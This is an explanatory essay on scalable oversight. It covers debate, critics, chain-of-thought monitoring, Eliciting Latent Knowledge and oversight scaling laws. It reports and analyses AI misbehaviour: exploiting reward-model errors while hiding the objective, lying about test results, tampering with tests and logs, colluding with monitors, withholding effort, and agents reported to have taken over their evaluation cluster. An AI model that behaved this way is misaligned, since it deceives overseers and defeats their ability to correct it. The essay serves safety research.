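In the example of the two lies, the agent starts making coverage claims because training rewards them. A policy that already has information about its overseer's mistakes might exploit them without being rewarded for it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They trained a model on synthetic articles, memos and chat logs that described these errors as real, then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of them.

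The model also exploited the other five, although the researchers had filtered them out of the demonstrations and given no reward for them. It even exploited errors that it first read about in a prompt. For example, after reading a news article which said that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, it put a pointless code block into an answer about solar panels. Reading such articles did not produce this behaviour until the model had practised exploiting other errors.

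A developer who repairs 47 faults in a critic may therefore still have a policy that searches for more. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, since the researchers taught the model explicit false beliefs and trained it to hide what it was doing. Outside the experiment, a policy would have to learn an overseer's weaknesses from scattered evidence or from published descriptions of the overseer.

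Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model's internals and training data discovered its objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not discover it.

### A check that never becomes a reward

A policy can learn any misbehaviour its overseer misses, so the developer needs a measure of honesty that has not been used in training. Experts can provide one by auditing random samples in depth, as long as their verdicts never enter a reward, a preference dataset or the critic's training data. The experts should also use different evidence than the critic does.

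Choosing between models by their results on the check also wears it out. Suppose the check passes a dishonest model one time in twenty, and the developer keeps training new versions until one passes. If 20 versions are all dishonest and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

When the check reveals a new kind of lie, the developer can write fresh examples of it to retrain the critic, and draw a new sample for the next check. If the developer trains on the experts' own cases, the policy's later score on those cases is no longer an independent measure of its honesty.

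### Rewarding what the reasoning reveals

The chain of thought already gives developers of reasoning models a possible independent check. If the coding agent writes "the tests won't start, but I'll report a pass", the overseer has proof of a lie without opening the log. The reasoning may also be the only evidence that an agent recognised a risk it failed to mention. The best argument for letting the reasoning affect the reward is that an overseer who can use it can penalise such lies heavily and spare honest errors.

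The objection is that training would then favour lies with innocent-looking reasoning. Lies that the agent admits in its reasoning would be like the claims about tests that never ran, caught 90 per cent of the time, and lies that it doesn't admit there would be like the coverage claims. As in the table, the kind that is easy to catch would disappear and the other kind would spread. The developer would also be less able to notice this, because the monitor that reads the reasoning would find fewer and fewer admissions. Earlier experiments in which penalties taught models to disguise their plans support the objection.

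OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning directly, but an automated search found that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, mostly agreed with the analysis. The episode suggests that limited grading does not necessarily ruin the evidence immediately, but it gives little guidance on how much grading would. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the reasoning.

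The debate training at Google DeepMind followed a similar rule. Neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's private reasoning, and that reasoning affected the reward only through whether its format was valid. A monitor could still read such reasoning after training.

Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, the developer still has to decide what to do when a monitor finds a lie in it. Fixing the critic or the task removes the reason for the lie. But if the developer retrains until the monitor stops raising alarms, this selects for models whose reasoning reveals little, even though no grader read it.

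## Whether the signal stays better as models outgrow their overseers

Researchers could test critics, debates and lie detectors because somebody knew which answers were right. Once models do work that no expert can verify, such tests are impossible, and a developer has to rely on arguments about whether these methods still work.

### Better on average, never worse, or able to keep pace

People who call amplified feedback better may mean that it improves labels on average, that it never makes them worse, or that it keeps pace as the policy becomes more capable. Experiments support an average improvement on some tasks and with some pairs of models, but they also show that assistance can make labels worse. Fact-checkers who saw an assistant's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided ones when the assistant was wrong, and one small model judge's accuracy fell from 72 to under 48 per cent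 after it read debates.

Help can also improve the labels for every new model and still not keep up with the models. The catch rates in this table are invented. As before, an honest admission earns 0.2, the penalty for a caught lie equals the reward for an undetected one, and there are no false alarms. The overseer therefore has to catch 40 per cent of lies to deter lying.

| Model generation | Lies caught without help | Lies caught with help | Does lying pay when the overseer has help? |
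|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | No |
| 2 | 30% | 65% | No |
| 3 | 15% | 45% | No |
| 4 | 5% | 30% | Yes |

Overseers with help catch 1.6 times as many lies as overseers without it in the first generation, and six times as many by the fourth. The policy learned to lie over the same period, but a study that compared only these two groups would show help becoming more valuable.

### Why assistance might keep pace

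The best reason for optimism is that assistants improve along with the policy, while a person working alone falls further behind with each generation. When a developer trains a more capable coding agent, a copy of the same model can serve as its critic, so the critic's ability to understand the agent's work grows as fast as the agent's ability to hide things in it.

Confirming a fault may also stay easier than finding one. It might take a superhuman reviewer to find the bug in a program with thousands of functions, but anyone can confirm it by running the program on an input that makes it crash. If most faults have a short demonstration like this, the person's work doesn't become harder as the agent's does. The theorem about ideal debates supports the same hope, since it shows that a judge who can check only small steps can use such debates to settle much larger questions.

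Models already seem to notice faults that they don't mention unprompted. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not flagged, but that it identified them immediately when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, explains in the article that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out flaws in its own work, because it would lose reward. A critic rewarded for finding flaws has the opposite incentive.

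But people do not improve from one model generation to the next, so the capability gap between critic and person widens even if there is none between agent and critic. Assistance keeps pace only if critics can keep turning what they detect into evidence that a person can check.

### What Google DeepMind's plan assumes

Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's plan on four assumptions about how AI will develop. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI systems surpassing human level, so they don't want to depend on human overseers alone. They find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, and therefore prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current training. They also think that AI systems that automate research could accelerate progress enough to leave people little time to react. Finally, they assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will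 not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

Amplified feedback depends most on continuity. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, a developer can test the help overseers get from AI at every step and repair it before relying on it again. The plan by Shah and colleagues covers systems as capable as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. Continuity doesn't guarantee enough time for the tests, because they measure it relative to computing power and research effort rather than calendar time.

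The plan also includes a second line of defence in case the first fails. The developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricts what it can access and monitors what it does. With these defences, the developer can tolerate some flaws in the training signal.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case sets out why a system can be considered safe for one particular use and backs each claim with evidence. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate and then defend four claims:

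1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, where both play their best strategies most of the time.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a limit ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The argument needs several further assumptions.

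| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters explore their options | Training can't reinforce a strategy that nobody tries | A model avoids good arguments so that training will not strengthen them |
| No obfuscated arguments | A false claim could otherwise win because neither side can find its flaw | The debate rules fail, or most useful arguments are too unstable for them |
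| Good human input | Human judgments, or simulations of them, settle the final small questions | People share a mistaken belief about some kind of question |
| Low stakes | The error rate never reaches zero | One action, or a series of coordinated ones, does serious damage |

Buhl and colleagues do not know how to guarantee exploration, but they list some early ideas. In one, a developer freezes one debater and keeps training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that it had not been holding back.

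To reduce human errors, they exclude questions that involve value judgments. Even so, the final questions would have to be much easier than those in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

The company keeps the stakes low by running two copies of the system. One advises researchers but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It uses debates to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the system at regular intervals.

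Low stakes have a mathematical definition. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system can stay within a constant multiple of

ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of steps. Take the constant as 1, ρ = 1 and k = 100. The limit is 100,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.1 per step. After 100 million steps it is one million, an average of 0.01. The system makes fewer costly mistakes as it learns from earlier ones. But if a single decision could cost everything the company has, the limit is larger than everything at stake and offers no protection.

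Recent events make the low-stakes assumption harder to defend. The assumption requires a secure environment, but according to the introduction to a lecture series by Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Minor sabotage can also add up. Yudelson and colleagues note that one sabotaged paper may do little damage, but many could gradually distort a whole field's conclusions. Resetting the data centre erases the agent's work there but doesn't remove its false papers from circulation.

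Buhl and colleagues think nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They hope better techniques will strengthen such arguments, and suggest combining them with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour, so that safety doesn't depend on one flawed argument.

### When the sensors are tampered with

The main objection to relying on better-informed overseers comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Christiano had helped propose both amplification and debate.

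In the report's central example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault with machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners watch through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, they would see nothing wrong. The AI predicts what happens in the vault, so its internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The owners would like to train a reporter, a component that reads this internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?"

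They can reward the reporter only by comparing its answers with their own judgments. A direct translator, which reports what the AI knows about the diamond, would score well. So would a human simulator, which reports what it predicts the owners would conclude from the evidence available to them.

| What happened | True answer | Owners' label, with the best help | Direct translator | Human simulator |
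|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | There | There | There | There |
| Theft with a picture that an assistant helps the owners spot | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with tampering that nobody can explain to the owners | Gone | There | Gone | There |

More sensors, better critics and longer debates help the owners recognise more thefts, but they do not rule out the human simulator, which can learn to predict what better-assisted owners will conclude. Suppose the owners misjudge 1 per cent of the training cases because of tampering they can't detect. They mark the direct translator wrong in those cases, but mark the simulator right in every training case. Training then rewards answers that look honest to the best-assisted overseer over answers that are honest, and no test based on the owners' judgments reveals the difference. The coding agent could create the same problem by altering the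 test program, the log and the machine that reruns the tests so that all of them show a pass.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that better help makes such cases rarer but doubts that they would disappear, because a model may learn from data faster than people can turn its knowledge into explanations.

A developer could also penalise slow reporters during training, to favour honesty over simulation. Predicting what a team with critics and sensors would conclude takes a lot of computation, while reporting a fact that the AI already represents may take very little. The penalty would backfire if the AI represented the vault in such unfamiliar terms that translating them took more computation than simulating people. The developer could instead ask many related questions and look for contradictions, but a good simulator would answer as consistently as a person who believed that the diamond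 was there.

Debate is one way to avoid having to read the AI's internal state. An opponent that knows about the theft can win by exposing it if it can point to a measurement that the thief failed to fake. If the thief has faked every measurement the judge understands, the opponent can only assert that the theft happened.

The objection also rests on a high standard, because the Center looks for a method that works in the worst case anyone can describe. A counterexample shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. That is enough to rule out a guarantee, though a developer might still judge the risk acceptable in low-stakes work.

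### Shared blind spots and collusion

Assistants made from the same model as the policy may overlook the same things it does. Transformer warns that models which help train their successors could pass on their blind spots, much as a message changes in a game of telephone. An instruction to check work carefully could become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

Earlier research suggests that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, so the best monitor for a policy may be a close relative. But a relative could also share the policy's values and biases. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, tested this with models trained to have different characters. When the models scored identical stories, their characters affected the scores, but they favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly.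 Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author belonged to their own family, so the experiment found none of the special insight that would justify choosing a relative. Scoring stories is very different from detecting deliberate sabotage, and critics from different model families remain a sensible precaution if they are capable enough.

Collusion is a more serious danger, because the critic would see the lie and keep quiet. Debate discourages this by rewarding the critic for exposing lies, but the reward has an effect only if the critic sometimes earns it. The same is true when training a policy that withholds good answers. If the critic exposes a lie in one debate out of 10,000, a million debates contain about 100 examples for training to reinforce. If it does so once in a billion debates, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that a million debates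 contain even one example.

The exploration guarantee that Buhl and colleagues want would address this case. To obtain it, a developer would have to show that neither debater was giving up substantial reward, but wouldn't have to define a conspiracy or prove that the models had none. Nobody yet has a robust way to show that debaters aren't giving up substantial reward.

### Persuading the judge

As models improve, both debaters become more persuasive, and the honest one can lose most of its advantage even if both improve equally. Suppose that telling the truth gives the honest debater an advantage of one point in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that it wins 73 per cent of debates. Then suppose that in each debate one side, chosen at random, finds a trick worth three points that works on the judge whatever the truth is. The honest debater now wins 98 per cent of the debates in which it has the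 trick and 12 per cent of those in which the liar has it, for an average of 55 per cent.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those debaters were much weaker than current models and under only mild pressure to persuade. A developer can leave less room for tricks by limiting the length of arguments, verifying quotations and showing the judge only the last small question. However, showing only that question also hides context that the judge may need in order to notice that it is misleading.

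### Whether the scheme assumes honest helpers

Critics often call amplified oversight circular because it seems to need a judge and a debating partner that are already truth-seeking. Defenders reply that the debating partner only has to respond to rewards, since the rules are supposed to make honest arguments win. They concede that the theorems often prove that honesty is always a winning strategy, not that it is the only one, and that reinforcement learning may settle on a different strategy from the one in the theorem.

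The judge has to aim at the truth. That is reasonable to assume of a person, but models would have to judge most of the debates. One proposal is to have each generation of models, once aligned, judge the next. Critics object that no existing model is fully aligned, so each generation would end up at most as well aligned as its judge. Defenders answer that a more capable model can also find more situations where a model would misbehave, which gives developers more cases to train the next generation on.

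Either effect could dominate. Suppose that each new judge misses 5 per cent of the kinds of lie its predecessor could recognise, but recognises 20 per cent of those its predecessor missed. If the first judge recognises every kind, the share recognised by later judges settles at 80 per cent. If later judges recognise none of the kinds their predecessors missed, that share falls to about 60 per cent after ten generations and keeps falling. Developers would need to measure both rates, and the rate of new discoveries is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of lie.

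Critics also ask how a debate could supervise an agent that acts continuously. The debate can happen afterwards, using the record of what the agent did. That suits training and audits, but it is too late to prevent harm from the actions under review.

Much of the disagreement is about whether ordinary human feedback works today. People who think it does see amplified oversight as a way to extend a successful method to harder tasks. Others think RLHF makes bad outputs less likely without giving models better aims, and they expect capable agents to seek out bad outputs when these achieve more. Some of them say that no result from current models could change their minds, because lies might stop being easier to refute at higher levels of capability. Under Google DeepMind's continuity assumption, current experiments are more informative, at least about the next few generations of models.

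### A signal good enough to shape the model

Amplified feedback may be useful even if a policy that maximised it would be dangerous. Training starts from a particular model and strengthens whatever led to the answers it rewarded, rather than searching every possible policy for the one with the highest reward. If early rewards teach the coding agent to report what the log contains, it may keep that habit and never try the elaborate tampering that would get a higher reward. On this view, the overseer only has to be right about the behaviour the agent tries, for long enough to establish honest habits.

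Evidence from training supports a limited version of this view. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, accuracy rose before the baseline policy learned to exploit the judge, so an imperfect signal was useful for a while. A more capable policy might find the exploit sooner. Developers who accept the argument have a reason to stop training early or limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but the argument gives them no way to tell when the signal has stopped being useful.

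### Correcting for what overseers believe

A developer can also try to infer what overseers value from judgments they made under false beliefs. Lang and Forré develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), following earlier work by Lang and colleagues on raters who see only part of what happened.

Suppose a rater can't see whether the tests passed. Report A leaves the rater 90 per cent sure that they did, and report B leaves the rater 50 per cent sure. The rater gives A a score of 0.86 and B a score of 0.30. If V₁ is the value of passing tests and V₀ the value of failing ones, then

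0.9V₁ + 0.1V₀ = 0.86

0.5V₁ + 0.5V₀ = 0.30.

The solution is V₁ = 1 and V₀ = −0.4. When report A follows failed tests, the developer can now replace the rater's 0.86 with −0.4.

The result depends heavily on what the developer assumes the rater believes. If the developer thinks report A leaves the rater only 70 per cent sure, the same scores give V₁ = 1.7 and V₀ = −1.1. If both reports leave the rater equally sure, the equations cannot separate the two values. Lang and Forré study when a less exact model of the rater's beliefs is enough, and tentatively suggest building one from the internal representations of a language model adapted to mimic raters. Google DeepMind's plan also mentions modelling systematic human errors and correcting for them.

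The correction requires knowing that the tests failed, which is easy with a trustworthy log. In the vault, it would require the hidden knowledge that the owners were trying to extract from the AI.

### Measuring the effect of a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side acts as overseer and the other tries to mislead it or escape detection. The games were debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a contest to hide or find a backdoor in code, and a wargame.

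They measured general capability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. A player who is Δ points weaker is expected to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)),

which is 9 per cent at a gap of 400 points. Engels and colleagues also estimated a separate rating for each role in each game, because a more capable model does not improve equally at overseeing and escaping. They modelled each of these ratings as flat at first, then rising with general capability, then flat again once a model has mastered the role.

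They used the fitted curves to study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the backdoor game and 9.4 per cent in the wargame when the final system was 400 general Elo points above the first overseer. Larger gaps lowered the estimated rates.

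A simplified calculation shows why adding steps to the chain has limited value. Suppose overseeing is easier than escaping, which gives the overseer a 300-point advantage. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 36 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 64 per cent of the time and both succeed 41 per cent of the time. With four steps, each is more likely to succeed, but all four succeed only 33 per cent of the time. Without the overseer's advantage, two steps succeed less often than one.

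These estimates are evidence against the claim that oversight automatically improves as fast as the models it oversees, but they do not give a failure rate for a real training run. Chatbot Arena ratings measure what users like, which is only loosely related to skill at lying or catching lies. The games also have a weaker model oversee a stronger one, whereas a developer can use a critic as strong as the policy, although the judge is still weaker.

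### How far current methods might reach

According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano now expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they accelerate research. In his lectures, Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial" and says that developers may need to slow down or stop.

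Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful about a smaller goal. Transformer reports that he thinks researchers can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. That model could then work on aligning systems smarter than people. He concedes that the field is still in "easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman. His approach would narrow the gap in ability between human overseers and the model they have to judge, but the overseers would still have to recognise whether the automated researcher was honest.

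Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longstanding critic of optimism about alignment, debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. They began by stating beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Irving signalled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them.

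Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about what such institutions can achieve. Irving does not claim that the problem is solved. In the debate safety case, he and other researchers wrote that no strong argument is yet possible. That paper treats the missing pieces as research problems on which gradual progress is possible and worthwhile. If Yudkowsky is right, such progress could make the next few models more honest but still leave developers unable to align the systems that follow.
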